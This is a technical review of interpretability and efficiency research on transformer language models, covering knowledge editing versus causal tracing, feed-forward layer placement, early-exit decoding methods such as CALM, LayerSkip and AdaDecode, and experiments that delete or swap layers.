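Of these methods, only ROME reliably changed the fact without also changing many facts about similar subjects. The poor result for knowledge neurons is compatible with Dai and colleagues' main finding, since neurons can help express a fact even if editing them isn't enough to write a new one. ROME's edits carried over to reworded prompts best when made at the last subject token and around layer 18, close to the tracing peak. Meng and colleagues took this as evidence that middle feed-forward layers store facts.

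Hase and colleagues questioned this by comparing tracing and editing on individual facts instead of averages. They used 652 facts that GPT-J completed correctly. ROME and its successor MEMIT make their edits in layers 4 to 9, but tracing placed many of the facts outside that range, including some in layers 1 to 3 and 16 to 20. If tracing finds where a fact is stored, edits at a layer should work best for the facts with large tracing effects there.

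Hase and colleagues found that editing a layer was no more successful for facts with a stronger tracing effect at that layer. They measured an edit's success by how much it raised the new answer's probability, as a share of the largest possible rise. At layer 6, this score had a correlation of −0.13 with the tracing effect, and at most layers the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer to edit explained 94.7% of the variation in scores, and adding the tracing effect for each fact increased this only to 94.8%.

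The tracing effect explained little even when the choice of layer left much of the variation in scores unexplained. ROME's average score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every tested layer except the last, so differences between facts at the same layer must have been small and may have left little for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other tasks, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Across these conditions, the choice of layer explained an average of 58.5% of the variation, and the tracing effect added at most 3.2 percentage points.

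Hase and colleagues suggest that causal tracing measures where hidden states carry a fact, which may differ from where an edit can change that fact. They don't conclude that the method is wrong. Because each layer adds to the residual stream, an edit at one layer may override what five or ten others contribute. Meng and colleagues had conjectured that any of the middle feed-forward layers could store any fact. That would explain why edits work at several middle layers, but not why they work almost as well at layer 1 or layer 25 of 28.

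Tracing may be more useful for choosing which token position to edit than which layer, since ROME works better on average at the last subject token than at other tokens. But a successful edit shows only that a layer can supply a fact, and the unedited model may still get that fact from other layers.

### Moving feed-forward layers before training

Ikeda, Yano and colleagues trained new models for *Layerwise Importance Analysis of Feed-Forward Networks in Transformer-based Language Models* (2025) to avoid the difficulty of editing finished ones. They left feed-forward layers out of some parts of the stack and widened the remaining ones to keep the total number of parameters nearly the same. They put the widened layers in one block at the bottom, middle or top, covering 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the stack. All the models used the Llama design with gated feed-forward layers.

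Putting the feed-forward parameters into only 10% to 30% of the layers usually hurt. On WikiText, perplexity was between 1.6% and 19.1% worse than in a uniform model. Accuracy at choosing the most natural continuation of a text fell by 0.4% to 6.5% in relative terms, with one exception. Models with feed-forward layers in the middle 70% of the stack did better than uniform ones at every size:

| Model | Middle 70%, average gain over uniform | Best design tested |
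|---|---|---|
| 285 million parameters, 12 layers | 3.78% | Top 90% (4.72%) |
| 570 million parameters, 24 layers | 1.81% | Middle 70% |
| 570 million parameters, 40 layers | 3.36% | Bottom 90% (3.41%) |
| 1.2 billion parameters, 40 layers | 1.29% | Middle 70% |

These are relative gains, so a rise in accuracy from 50% to 51.5% would count as 3%. The averages cover six tasks for the three smaller models and eight for the largest. Ikeda and colleagues tried only three alternatives to the uniform design on the largest model. Putting feed-forward layers in the middle 70% of the stack was always among the best designs, but the differences are too small to establish that it is better than putting them in 90%.

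One of the tasks, zsRE, consists of factual questions. The middle 70% design improved accuracy on it by 3.80% in the 24-layer model and by 3.06% in the 1.2-billion-parameter model, while the bottom 70% design lowered it by 0.54% in the 24-layer model. This fits the idea that middle feed-forward layers are particularly useful for recalling facts. But some 40-layer models with only 10% to 30% of their feed-forward layers also beat the uniform model on zsRE, though they did worse on most other tasks. Models can apparently learn to recall facts with their feed-forward parameters in quite different places.

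Ikeda and colleagues also gave each layer an importance score, which was above average for layers 3 to 10 of 12, 7 to 18 of 24 and 5 to 28 of 40. They divided each design's loss in performance equally among the layers without a feed-forward part, then averaged each layer's share over all the designs that removed its feed-forward part. This method favours the middle layers. Designs that kept 70% or 90% of the feed-forward parts usually did well, and they removed them only from layers towards the ends of the stack. The central layers lost theirs only in designs that kept half or fewer, and performance generally fell as more were removed, although one 40-layer model that kept only the bottom half still beat the uniform design by 2.15% on average. The middle layers could therefore score higher even if a layer's position made no difference. Direct comparisons between designs of the same width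 are better evidence.

### Storage, retrieval or causal importance?

Restoring a feed-forward layer's output could bring back the answer for several reasons. The layer might store the fact in its parameters, or retrieve it by turning a representation of the subject into one of the subject's attributes. It might also only prepare or pass on information that the model needs for the answer.

Retrieval in the lower and middle layers is the most likely explanation for the rise in the attributes rate and for the results of tests that hold feed-forward outputs to their corrupted values. The evidence for storage in these layers is weaker. *MLPs are Hebbians* (2026) cites editing studies as strong evidence that feed-forward layers, also called MLPs, store facts, but Hase and colleagues' results weaken that argument, at least for claims about particular layers. The paper also cites findings that the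 number of facts a trained model can store grows with its size at about the best rate theory allows. Those findings concern the model's total capacity and don't show at what depth it stores the facts.

Attention layers may store some facts too. Geva and colleagues used the parameters of each attention head to work out which tokens it would promote when it attended to a subject token. They found a head whose parameters linked the subject directly to the answer in 30.2% of the cases where attention produced the answer in GPT-2 XL, and in 39.3% of such cases in GPT-J. In GPT-2 XL, these links were spread over 150 heads, mostly in layers 24 to 45. The analysis is approximate because it used token embeddings instead of the enriched hidden states that these heads receive.

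*Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (2026) still describes attention as moving information between positions and feed-forward layers as recalling facts. But if Geva and colleagues' interpretation of the attention heads is right, those heads also do some of the recall, in layers well above the feed-forward layers that tracing identifies.

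## How early can a model stop and still generate the same text?

A model needs its upper layers to say where the Space Needle is, because attention in those layers brings the answer to the last position. Many other tokens don't require recalling a fact. For example, "of" is easy to guess after "The Space Needle is in the city". Early exit generates such easy tokens from an intermediate layer and skips the layers above it.

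Geva and colleagues used feed-forward updates to build a rule for stopping early on single predictions. Stopping early is harder when the model generates a whole text, because a wrong token becomes part of the input for every later token and can change the rest of the text. Every early exit also leaves gaps in the key-value cache.

### Training a decoder to stop at any layer

Elbayad, Gu and colleagues (2019), in *Depth-Adaptive Transformer*, trained translation models that could produce each token from any of six decoder layers. Only the decoder stops early. It generates the translation while attending to the output of an encoder, which processes the source sentence.

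The researchers attached an output classifier, which does the job of an unembedding, to each of the $N = 6$ decoder layers. Training then minimised the average loss over all the exits:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{t}\log p_n(y_t)$$

Here $p_n(y_t)$ is the probability that the exit at layer $n$ gives to the correct token $y_t$. This assumes that every earlier token has passed through all the layers, which stops being true once tokens exit at different depths. Elbayad and colleagues therefore also tried a more realistic version, in which earlier tokens exited at random layers during training. It did slightly worse, even when they tested both versions with random exits. On German-to-English translation, the simple version scored 35.5 BLEU and the realistic one 35.3. (BLEU measures, from 0 to 100, how closely a translation's word sequences match a human one.)

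The best stopping rule on this task was a small classifier that decides after each layer whether to stop. Its training target was the lowest layer whose top token was already correct, with a small penalty for depth. The model scored 34.73 BLEU using an average of 1.42 layers per token, while a standard decoder scored 34.8 using all six layers.

That is a 76% reduction, but the task needs little decoder depth. A standard decoder with only one layer, trained separately, scored 33.7. The encoder was the same size in every model and probably accounted for much of the translation quality. On a much larger English-to-French dataset, the best rule needed 2.40 layers, or 40% of the stack, to match the full decoder's 43.4 BLEU. Two different translations can also match a human one equally well, so equal scores don't show that the models generated the same text.

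### What later tokens need from skipped layers

Suppose the fifth token of a text exits at layer 3 of 8, and the sixth token runs up to layer 7. At layer 7, the sixth token needs the fifth token's key and value. The model would normally compute these from the fifth token's hidden state after layer 6, but it never computed that state because it stopped processing the fifth token at layer 3.

Elbayad and colleagues copied the last available hidden state upwards and applied the higher layer's own matrices to it. Leaving out normalisation, the missing key and value become

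$$k^{(7)} = h_3 W_K^{(7)}, \qquad v^{(7)} = h_3 W_V^{(7)}$$

The copied $h_3$ only approximates the missing $h_6$, but it may be fairly close because each layer adds to the residual stream instead of replacing it. Elbayad and colleagues thought this was also why the model could handle random exits that weren't used in training.

By their count, the two multiplications that fill the gaps take $4d^2$ operations for each skipped layer. Running the layer in full takes at least $28d^2$ when the feed-forward layer has the classic width, so a skipped layer still needs up to a seventh as many operations. However, the hardware can process all the skipped layers at the same time because they start from the same copied state.

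In *Confident Adaptive Language Modeling*, Schuster, Fisch and colleagues (2022) measured how much copying states harms the generated text. They had T5, an encoder-decoder model, summarise news articles, using a version with eight decoder layers and trained exits. To separate the effect of copied states from that of wrong tokens, they used an oracle, a stopping rule with information a real system wouldn't have. It exited at the first layer whose top token matched the last layer's.

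The full model scored 38.32 on ROUGE-L, which measures how much of a reference summary's wording appears in the same order in the generated one. The oracle scored 38.24 using an average of 1.53 layers per token. Copying the keys and values instead of the hidden state lowered the score to 23.02. Each layer learns its own key and query matrices together, so a layer 7 query matches poorly with a key made for layer 3.

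### How CALM decides when to stop

A real system has to judge from the current layer whether the upper layers would change the token. Schuster and colleagues called their system CALM and compared three measures of confidence:

- The probability gap is the difference between the two highest token probabilities at the current layer. If they are 85% and 5%, the confidence is 0.80.
- Hidden-state similarity is the cosine similarity between the hidden states after the current layer and the one before. A value near 1 means that the last layer barely changed the direction of the vector.
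- The exit classifier is a linear classifier, trained with the rest of the model frozen, that predicts whether the current top token matches the last layer's.

The model exits when the confidence reaches a threshold. Early mistakes do more harm because more text follows them, so for some tasks the threshold starts higher and falls as the text grows:

$$\lambda_t = 0.9\lambda + 0.1e^{-\tau t/N}$$

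In this formula, $t$ is the token's position, $N$ is the maximum length of the output and $\tau$ sets how fast the threshold falls. With $\lambda = 0.8$ and $\tau = 4$, the threshold drops from 0.82 at the start to about 0.72 at the end.

To choose $\lambda$, the user first sets a tolerance $\delta$ for how far the output may differ from the full model's, on a scale from 0 to 1. For summaries, the distance is one minus the ROUGE-L score between the two texts. CALM then tries thresholds from strict to loose on a set of $n$ calibration prompts. At each one, it tests whether the average distance $\hat{E}$ is far enough below the tolerance to rule out luck. A simple version of the test computes

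$$p = e^{-2n(\delta - \hat{E})^2}$$

and accepts the threshold if $p$ is at most 0.05. With 500 prompts and a tolerance of 0.10, an average distance of 0.04 gives $p = 0.027$ and passes. If the next threshold gives a distance of 0.05, then $p = 0.082$, and CALM stops and keeps the previous one. Schuster and colleagues used a somewhat tighter formula.

The procedure guarantees, with 95% confidence, that the average distance on similar prompts stays within the tolerance. It guarantees nothing about any single text. The average number of decoder layers per token, out of eight, was:

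| Task | Probability gap, $\delta = 0.10$ | Hidden-state similarity, $\delta = 0.10$ | Classifier, $\delta = 0.10$ | Probability gap, $\delta = 0.25$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries | 5.73 | 8.00 | 7.16 | 2.62 |
| English-to-French translation | 3.35 | 7.68 | 5.50 | 1.76 |
| Questions about a paragraph | 1.65 | 2.00 | 2.59 | 1.03 |

The probability gap used the fewest layers on all three tasks. At the looser tolerance, it made generation 1.9 to 2.8 times as fast. But using it requires scoring the whole vocabulary after every layer, which more than doubled the total number of operations for summaries at the stricter tolerance. Generation was still 1.41 times as fast there, because the next layer can start while the check is running. The classifier used more layers but takes so little compute that it reached almost the same speed.

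Under the stricter tolerance, generating summaries required an average of 5.73 layers, far more than the oracle's 1.53. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the oracle's text only had to score well against the reference summaries. Still, most of the potential saving seems to depend on knowing in advance which tokens the upper layers won't change.

### Checking the draft with the remaining layers

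A system can also exit early on every token and correct the mistakes afterwards. *LayerSkip* (Elhoushi, Shrivastava et al., 2024) did this with Llama models, which have a decoder but no encoder.

They first applied the logit lens to the original Llama 7B as it completed one programming problem. A token needed 23.45 of the 32 layers on average, so even a perfect stopping rule would save only about a quarter of the computation. The word "for" at the start of a simple loop needed all 32. For another token, the predicted word was "range" as early as layer 7, something else between layers 22 and 26, and then "range" again.

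LayerSkip changes training in two ways to make the lower layers more useful. First, it uses layer dropout, randomly skipping layers and skipping upper layers more often. With a maximum rate of 10%, it never skips the first layer of a 32-layer model, skips a middle one about 4% of the time, and skips the last one 10% of the time. Second, it adds a loss at the intermediate layers, as in the translation models, but all layers share one unembedding. Applying this loss to every layer at every step slowed training and made the last layer less accurate, so each step applies it to only some of the layers, in rotation.

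Generation then alternates between two stages:

1. The model drafts several tokens, for example 12, by running only its first layers, up to a fixed exit.
2. The remaining layers process all the drafted tokens at once. The model keeps the draft up to the first token that differs from its own full-depth choice, and replaces that token.

The second stage saves time because a transformer can check 12 known tokens in parallel but has to generate unknown ones one at a time. This general method is called speculative decoding, and it normally uses a separate small model to write the draft. In LayerSkip, drafting fills the cache for the lower layers and checking fills it for the upper ones, so the cache has no gaps.

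Elhoushi and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B on another 52 billion tokens, then had it summarize news articles with an exit at layer 8 of 32. When the upper layers checked the drafted tokens, they accepted 68.9% of them, and the summaries scored 0.078 on ROUGE-2, which counts shared word pairs. The original model scored 0.079. Without checking, the score fell to 0.012. So an early exit can agree with the full model on about two-thirds of tokens and still produce almost worthless text. If each token had an independent 68.9% chance of being right, 12 tokens in a row would all be right only about 1% of the time.

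Checking also changes which exit is best. The researchers trained a 24-layer Llama model to turn spoken-style requests into structured commands, where only an exact match counts:

| Exit layer (of 24) | Exact matches without checking | Drafted tokens accepted | Speedup with checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 62.9% | 76.0% | 2.0× |
| 12 | 79.4% | 97.6% | 1.64× |
| 18 | 83.3% | 98.9% | 1.24× |

Exiting at layer 6 produces the most mistakes but gives the largest speedup, because its drafts take little enough compute to make up for the rejected tokens. With checking, all three exits reached 82.9%, compared with 85.9% for the same model without LayerSkip training. Checking makes the output match that of the retrained model at full depth, which may be slightly worse than the original.

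### Starting the next token before finishing the last

*AdaDecode* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2025) leaves the original model unchanged. It trains one $d \times d$ matrix for each of three intermediate layers and applies it before the model's own unembedding. This is a tuned lens without the added constant. In Llama 3.1 8B, the three matrices total 48 million parameters.

When an intermediate layer gives a token a probability above a threshold, usually 75%, AdaDecode adds that token to the text and starts on the next one before running the upper layers for the first. It runs those layers later, together with the same layers for the tokens that follow. Every token eventually passes through every layer. The speedups come from doing more work in parallel, so they don't show that any layer was unnecessary.

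Once the upper layers have run, AdaDecode checks the early tokens. Let $p$ be the probability that the intermediate layer gave the token and $p^*$ the probability from the last layer. The method accepts the token with probability

$$\min\left(1, \frac{p^*}{p}\right)$$

Suppose the early exit gives "baseball" a probability of 80% and the last layer gives it 60%. When the early exit picks "baseball", AdaDecode keeps it three-quarters of the time, which brings its overall probability down to 60%. After a rejection, AdaDecode draws a replacement from the tokens that the last layer gives a higher probability than the early exit did. The final text therefore has the same probabilities as ordinary generation, even when the model samples its tokens.

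The speedup for Llama 3.1 8B was 1.14× on news summaries, 1.48× on math problems and 1.51× on programming. The largest, 1.73×, came from CodeLlama 34B on programming. On the same programming problems, Wei, Chen and colleagues changed one part of the method at a time for Llama 3.1 8B:

| Version | Match with ordinary output | Speedup |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.996 | 1.51× |
| No checking | 0.652 | 1.64× |
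| Original unembedding, no trained matrices | 0.995 | 0.84× |
| Matrices trained on all three tasks together | 0.998 | 1.29× |

In principle, the full method should match perfectly, and the researchers attribute the small difference to rounding. Without the check by the upper layers, the match fell to 0.652, although those layers reject only about 6% of early tokens at a slightly higher threshold. With the original unembedding, the intermediate layers' predictions were rarely confident enough for the model to exit early, and the extra checks made generation slower than normal. The matrices work best when researchers train them for one kind of text, as the last row shows.

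### Do newer models leave less to skip?

CALM and LayerSkip both use models trained to exit early. *The Diminishing Returns of Early-Exit Decoding in Modern LLMs* (Wei, Du and colleagues, March 2026) tests how well models exit early without such training. It argues that newer models are less suited to early exit than older ones.

The study compared each layer's output with the last layer's by measuring the cosine similarity of the hidden states, the cosine similarity of the logits, and the overlap between the top ten tokens. In Llama 2 7B, similarity rose early and fairly smoothly. In Llama 3 8B and the Qwen models, it stayed low through most of the layers and rose sharply near the end.

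To summarise a model in one number, they combined similarity with the skip ratio. For an exit at layer $\ell$ of $L$, the skip ratio is $w_\ell = (L - \ell)/L$. A linear rescaling turns the similarity $S_\ell$ into a number $\tilde{S}_\ell$ between 0 and 1, and the score for the layer is

$$A_\ell = \tilde{S}_\ell^{\,\alpha}\, w_\ell^{\,1-\alpha}$$

The early-exit adaptability score is the average of $A_\ell$ over all layers except the last. Wei, Du and colleagues don't state the value of $\alpha$, which sets the balance between the two parts. The following example uses $\alpha = 0.5$, the rescaling $\tilde{S} = (S + 1)/2$, and invented similarities for a 32-layer model:

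| Exit layer | Skip ratio | Similarity | Rescaled similarity | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.75 | 0.0 | 0.5 | $\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.75} = 0.61$ |
| 16 | 0.50 | 0.2 | 0.6 | $\sqrt{0.6 \times 0.50} = 0.55$ |
| 24 | 0.25 | 0.6 | 0.8 | $\sqrt{0.8 \times 0.25} = 0.45$ |

Layer 8 scores highest even though its output has no similarity to the final one. The rescaling turns a similarity of zero into 0.5, so skipping layers raises the score even when the result would be useless. If the similarity were zero at every layer, the model's overall score would be between 0.47 and 0.50 for any value of $\alpha$. The reported scores were 0.52 for Llama 2 7B and 0.46 for Llama 3 8B. The difference between them may be real, but both scores are close to what a model with no usable exits would get.

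The oracle test is easier to interpret. It runs all the layers for each token, then takes the token from the first layer whose logits are similar enough to the last layer's. For each model and task, the researchers chose the similarity threshold that skipped the most layers while costing at most five percentage points of accuracy. They used MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems:

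| Model | MMLU accuracy, full → early exit | MMLU skip ratio | GSM8K accuracy, full → early exit | GSM8K skip ratio | Adaptability score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 41% → 38% | 4.69% | 21% → 17% | 2.13% | 0.52 |
| Llama 3 8B | 54% → 52% | 0.18% | 37% → 33% | 0.04% | 0.46 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 76% → 73% | 0.32% | 85% → 82% | 0.18% | 0.47 |
| Qwen 2 7B | 24% → 24% | 0.00% | 53% → 53% | 0.00% | 0.36 |
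| Qwen 3 8B | 41% → 39% | 0.10% | 54% → 51% | 0.62% | 0.51 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 74% → 69% | 7.26% | 61% → 57% | 4.48% | 0.59 |

Both smaller Llama models have 32 layers, so a skip ratio of 4.69% on MMLU means that Llama 2 7B skipped an average of 1.5 layers per token. Llama 3 8B's ratio of 0.18% means that it skipped 0.06 layers per token, or about one layer every 17 tokens. On GSM8K, Llama 2 skipped only two-thirds of a layer per token but gave almost a fifth fewer correct answers.

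### How strong is the evidence for a decline?

Wei, Du and colleagues used only 100 prompts from each dataset, so each question counts for one percentage point. An accuracy near 50% has a standard error of about five points, which is as large as the drop in accuracy they allowed. The comparison between full depth and early exit is somewhat more precise because both used the same questions, but a few changed answers could still have changed the chosen threshold and therefore the skip ratio.

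The MMLU result for Qwen 2 7B is weak evidence about early exit because the full model got only 24% right on four-option questions, where guessing would get 25%. It solved 53% of the math problems, so the prompt or the method used to extract its answers probably failed on MMLU. Qwen 3 8B also scored only 41% on MMLU, the same as the much older Llama 2 7B.

Whether scores fall or rise across generations depends heavily on the starting model. Most later models score lower than Llama 2 7B, the only older standard transformer in the comparison, but scores within the Qwen family rise from 0.36 for Qwen 2 to 0.41 for Qwen 2.5 and 0.51 for Qwen 3.

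GPT-OSS-20B, which dates from 2025, is a further problem because it had the highest score and the highest skip ratios. It is also a mixture-of-experts model, although Wei, Du and colleagues conclude that dense transformers, which use all their parameters for every token, are generally better suited to early exit. They base this on one dense Qwen 3 model, one Qwen 3 mixture-of-experts model and one Mamba model, which has a different architecture. The two Qwen models also differ in size, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the experts.

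Using cosine similarity to compare logits may have inflated GPT-OSS-20B's score. Adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged but can greatly raise the cosine similarity. For example, the logits (11, 10, 9) and (9, 10, 11) rank three tokens in opposite orders, yet their cosine similarity is 0.99. GPT-OSS-20B's logits were similar across most layers while its top ten tokens kept changing. A large offset shared by all the logits would produce this pattern. It wouldn't explain why the model's accuracy held up at higher skip ratios, so the model may also be somewhat easier to stop early.

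The oracle isn't a true upper limit either, because a similarity threshold misses exits where the top token already matches the last layer's but the other logits still differ. If the program always picks the most probable token, an oracle could exit at the first layer with a matching top token, as in CALM, and still reproduce the text exactly, as long as the cache was complete. The single programming example in LayerSkip suggests that this could save about a quarter of the layers in the original Llama 7B. However, the oracle test was easier than real early exit in one way, because it ran every layer for every token and so never left gaps in the cache.

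Better evidence for a decline comes from LayerSkip. Before retraining their models, Elhoushi and colleagues tested exits halfway up the stack:

| Model | MMLU, last layer | MMLU, middle layer | Wikipedia perplexity, last layer | Wikipedia perplexity, middle layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 46.0% | 38.9% | 4.32 | 1,900 |
| Llama 2 13B | 55.2% | 49.2% | 3.97 | 507 |
| Llama 3 8B | 66.5% | 27.6% | 5.63 | 110,000 |

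The middle layers of the Llama 2 models could still answer many multiple-choice questions, while Llama 3's did little better than guessing. None of the middle layers was usable for ordinary text. On open-ended factual questions, Llama 2 7B's accuracy fell from 25.1% at the last layer to 0.06% at the middle one. A multiple-choice answer is a single token chosen from four letters, whereas an open-ended answer is several tokens, each chosen from the whole vocabulary.

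Elhoushi and colleagues suspected that the amount of training affects how early a model can stop. They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on about 26, 52 and 105 billion tokens. With more training, perplexity on program code fell at the last layer but rose drastically at the middle layer. Wei, Du and colleagues saw a similar change across saved copies of Pythia 12B from different stages of training. Early in training, similarity to the final output rose steadily with depth, but by the end of training it stayed low through the middle layers. They also found that the instruction-tuned version of Qwen 3 4B aligned with its final output at later layers than the base version did.

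These comparisons within a single model or design are better evidence of the decline than the scores across model families. Longer training seems to make middle layers harder to read with the final unembedding, and newer models usually train for longer.

### What untrained and trained exits measure

An untrained exit generates text by applying the logit lens to a middle layer. It can fail because the layer hasn't yet determined the right token, or because the layer already contains the right prediction but represents it differently from the last layer.

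Llama 3's perplexities suggest that a different representation is often the problem. On a collection of books, its middle layer had a perplexity of 269,000. Giving every token the same probability would give a perplexity equal to the vocabulary size, about 128,000. A layer can't do worse than that just by lacking information, so it must be assigning high probabilities to the wrong tokens, as the rotated states in the earlier toy model did.

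AdaDecode shows that a simple correction recovers much of the prediction. Its matrices are linear and process each token separately, yet they made the intermediate layers of Llama 3.1 8B useful as exits, which they weren't before. That model has an adaptability score of 0.46, the same as Llama 3. Low scores on untrained exits therefore don't show that a model needs its upper layers to determine every token.

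But the success of a trained matrix doesn't show that the model had already chosen the token either. Like a tuned lens, the matrix may have learned to predict the final output from clues in the hidden state. AdaDecode also trained its matrices on the model's own answers to one type of task, which makes such prediction easier. This doesn't matter if the only goal is faster text, because the upper layers check every prediction.

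LayerSkip changes the layers themselves. After its training, the middle layer of Llama 2 7B had a perplexity of 8.12 on Wikipedia instead of 1,900. This shows that 16 layers can learn to predict text fairly well when trained to, but not what those layers did in the original model. The training can also make the last layer less accurate, at least in newer models. For Llama 3 8B, accuracy on MMLU fell from 66.5% to 60.5% at the last layer, and the middle layer reached only 38.1%.

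### When an earlier layer does better than the last

All these methods treat the last layer's output as the standard, but an earlier layer sometimes gives a better answer. Kaya and colleagues called this "overthinking" in 2019, in work on image classifiers that reached the right answer at an intermediate layer and then changed it to a wrong one.

In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) found a similar effect in language models. They gave models prompts with several worked examples, followed by a new question. The answers in the examples were correct in some prompts and wrong in others. A prompt with wrong answers might label a glowing film review "negative" and a hostile one "positive", then ask about a third review.

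The researchers decoded predictions at each layer. In the early layers, the models behaved much the same with correct and incorrect examples. At some critical layer the two cases diverged sharply, and accuracy with incorrect examples kept falling after that. Belrose and colleagues' tuned-lens results on similar prompts fit this pattern.

Halawi and colleagues traced part of the effect to attention heads in the late layers that attend to the earlier examples and copy their false answers. Removing these heads reduced the overthinking. The removal is stronger evidence than the decoded predictions alone because it changes the model's output, so the result doesn't depend on whether the lens decodes the early layers correctly.

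Whether the last layer is worse depends on the goal. Reversed labels in a prompt could be a mistake or a request to reverse the labels. If they are a request, the late heads correctly follow the examples, which the early layers haven't yet taken into account. Stopping early would then remove the false answers but also the model's ability to learn from the prompt.

An early exit can also beat the full model when there are no misleading examples. For one news article in Schuster and colleagues' paper, a looser exit threshold produced a summary that was less like the full model's but closer to the human reference. On average, the gains from stopping early are small at best. In the German-to-English test, the trained decoder scored 35.0 BLEU at layer 5 and 34.9 at layer 6, a difference too small to show that either layer is better.

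*DoLa* (2023), short for "decoding by contrasting layers", uses earlier layers in the opposite way. Instead of trusting an earlier layer's prediction, it compares that prediction with the last layer's and favours tokens that have gained probability in between. The aim is more factual text, on the assumption that upper layers add factual knowledge that lower layers lack. Invented probabilities for the prompt "The capital of Australia is" show how the comparison can change the answer:

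| Token | Earlier layer | Last layer | Last layer divided by earlier layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sydney | 40% | 50% | 1.25 |
| Canberra | 5% | 40% | 8 |

"Sydney" has the highest probability in the last layer, but "Canberra" has the higher ratio. The ratio can't be the only criterion, since a nonsense token whose probability rose from one in a billion to one in a million would have a ratio of 1,000. The choice has to be limited to tokens that already have a reasonably high probability in the last layer.

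The contrast fits the evidence that attention brings factual answers to the last position in the upper layers. But in the overthinking experiments it would favor the false answers, because they gain probability in those layers. It also requires meaningful predictions from the earlier layer. If the final unembedding decodes the middle layers of Llama 3 as poorly as their perplexities suggest, a ratio based on one of those layers could reflect decoding errors more than any growth in factual knowledge.

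## What happens when layers are skipped, swapped or removed?

An early exit skips every layer above the stopping point. Researchers can also remove a single layer from the middle of the stack and run the rest as usual. If the model then predicts a different token, the original prediction depended on the missing layer in some way. If it predicts the same token, the layer may have added little, or other layers may have made up for its absence.

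### Deleting or swapping one layer

*The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (Lad, Lee and colleagues, 2024) tests two kinds of change on four GPT-2 and four Pythia models with 124 million to 6.9 billion parameters. A deletion removes one layer and passes its input straight to the next. A swap runs two neighbouring layers in the opposite order, so that layers 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 become 1, 2, 4, 3, 5. The researchers ran a million tokens of varied text through each altered model, without retraining, and checked how often its most likely next token matched the original model's.

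In one study, models reportedly kept 72% to 95% of their original top predictions after layers were deleted or swapped. That range can't include the first layer, because deleting or moving it ruined every model's predictions. The damaged models spread their probability thinly over many words instead of getting stuck on one. The effect of swapping the last two layers varied by model. In some models it was about as harmful as disturbing the first layer, while the GPT-2 models kept most of their predictions.

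As with early exits, mismatches add up over a text. If mismatches were independent, even an altered model that matched the original on 95% of tokens would match it on 20 tokens in a row only 36% of the time.

Swapping two layers in the middle of the stack did less harm than deleting one. After a swap, both layers still add their outputs to the residual stream, and the order of addition doesn't affect the sum. The result changes only because each layer receives a slightly different input.

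In *No Free Swap*, Garcia (2026) compared swapping two layers with replacing one of them with a copy of the other, so that one layer runs twice and the other not at all. In the 24-layer GPT-2, replacing a layer with its neighbour changed the output by a KL divergence of less than 0.10 for 22 of the 23 neighbouring pairs, but by 2.60 for the remaining pair, the first two layers. Swaps did no more harm than replacements in any model Garcia tested, which fits the idea that keeping both layers' outputs in the sum helps.

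### Four proposed stages

The uneven damage led Lad and colleagues to a hypothesis, that a model processes each token in four overlapping stages:

| Stage | Rough position | Proposed function |
|---|---|---|
| Detokenization | First layers | Combine neighbouring tokens into words and names |
| Feature engineering | Up to about the middle | Build up information about meaning |
| Prediction ensembling | From about the middle | Turn that information into candidates for the next token |
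| Residual sharpening | Last layers | Remove information that no longer helps and settle the probabilities |

They looked for separate evidence of each stage, in up to 16 models from the GPT-2, Pythia, Phi, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5 families.

To look for detokenization, they measured which tokens attention heads attend to. Heads in the lower layers attended much more to nearby tokens, and this bias faded with depth. They also gave Pythia 2.8B sequences of 16 tokens in which the last four either formed a single word, such as "refurbishments", or didn't. When the tokens formed a word, one head near the bottom of the model attended from the word's last token mainly to its first. This shows that some heads join tokens into words, but Csordás and colleagues point out that the broader trend is ambiguous, because upper heads may attend less to the last few tokens simply by spreading their attention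 over more of the text.

Lad and colleagues also describe the first layer as an extension of the embedding that depends only on the current token. This is true of the first feed-forward layer in Pythia, because it runs in parallel with attention. In GPT-2, the first feed-forward layer comes after attention, so its output can also depend on earlier tokens.

The evidence for feature engineering comes from probes that detected whether a word such as "bank" had the same meaning in two sentences. Their accuracy rose through the lower layers, peaked around the middle and then fell. The logit lens gave no confident prediction in the middle layers. Lad and colleagues concluded that these layers hold information about meaning that the model hasn't yet turned into a prediction. The probe results support the claim that the information is there, but the evidence that the model hasn't yet formed a prediction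 is weaker, because the logit lens can miss predictions in the middle layers.

To study prediction ensembling, the researchers unembedded each feed-forward neuron's value vector, which gave every token a score. They called a neuron a prediction neuron if a few tokens had unusually high scores, and a suppression neuron if a few had unusually low scores. Prediction neurons began to appear around the middle layers and were most common about 85% of the way through the model. The logit lens's output approached the final prediction fastest where these neurons became common. The labels are less reliable for the gated Llama and Qwen models, where a negative coefficient reverses a neuron's effect.

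They then tested whether several neurons together predict better than one. In GPT-2 XL, they trained probes on 32 of these neurons to tell from 24 tokens of context whether the next token would end in "-ing". The best single neurons were suppression neurons, and these were about as accurate as the model itself. Probes that combined several prediction neurons beat both the single neurons and the model. This shows that the information is spread over many neurons, but the model may not combine them the way the probe does.

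Residual sharpening has some experimental support. Suppression neurons outnumber prediction neurons in the last few layers, where the feed-forward outputs also have the largest norm. Running each layer in a block of five twice made the final probabilities more concentrated when the block was in the upper half of the model. Repeating layers at 80% to 90% of the model's depth also improved some benchmark scores. However, boosting the leading tokens concentrates the probabilities too, as does suppressing the others, so the greater concentration doesn't show that these layers mainly remove information.

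The deletion effects and neuron trends are measurements, while the functions in the table are interpretations. Lad and colleagues say that the boundaries between stages are approximate, that stages may overlap within a layer, and that individual tokens may not follow the average pattern.

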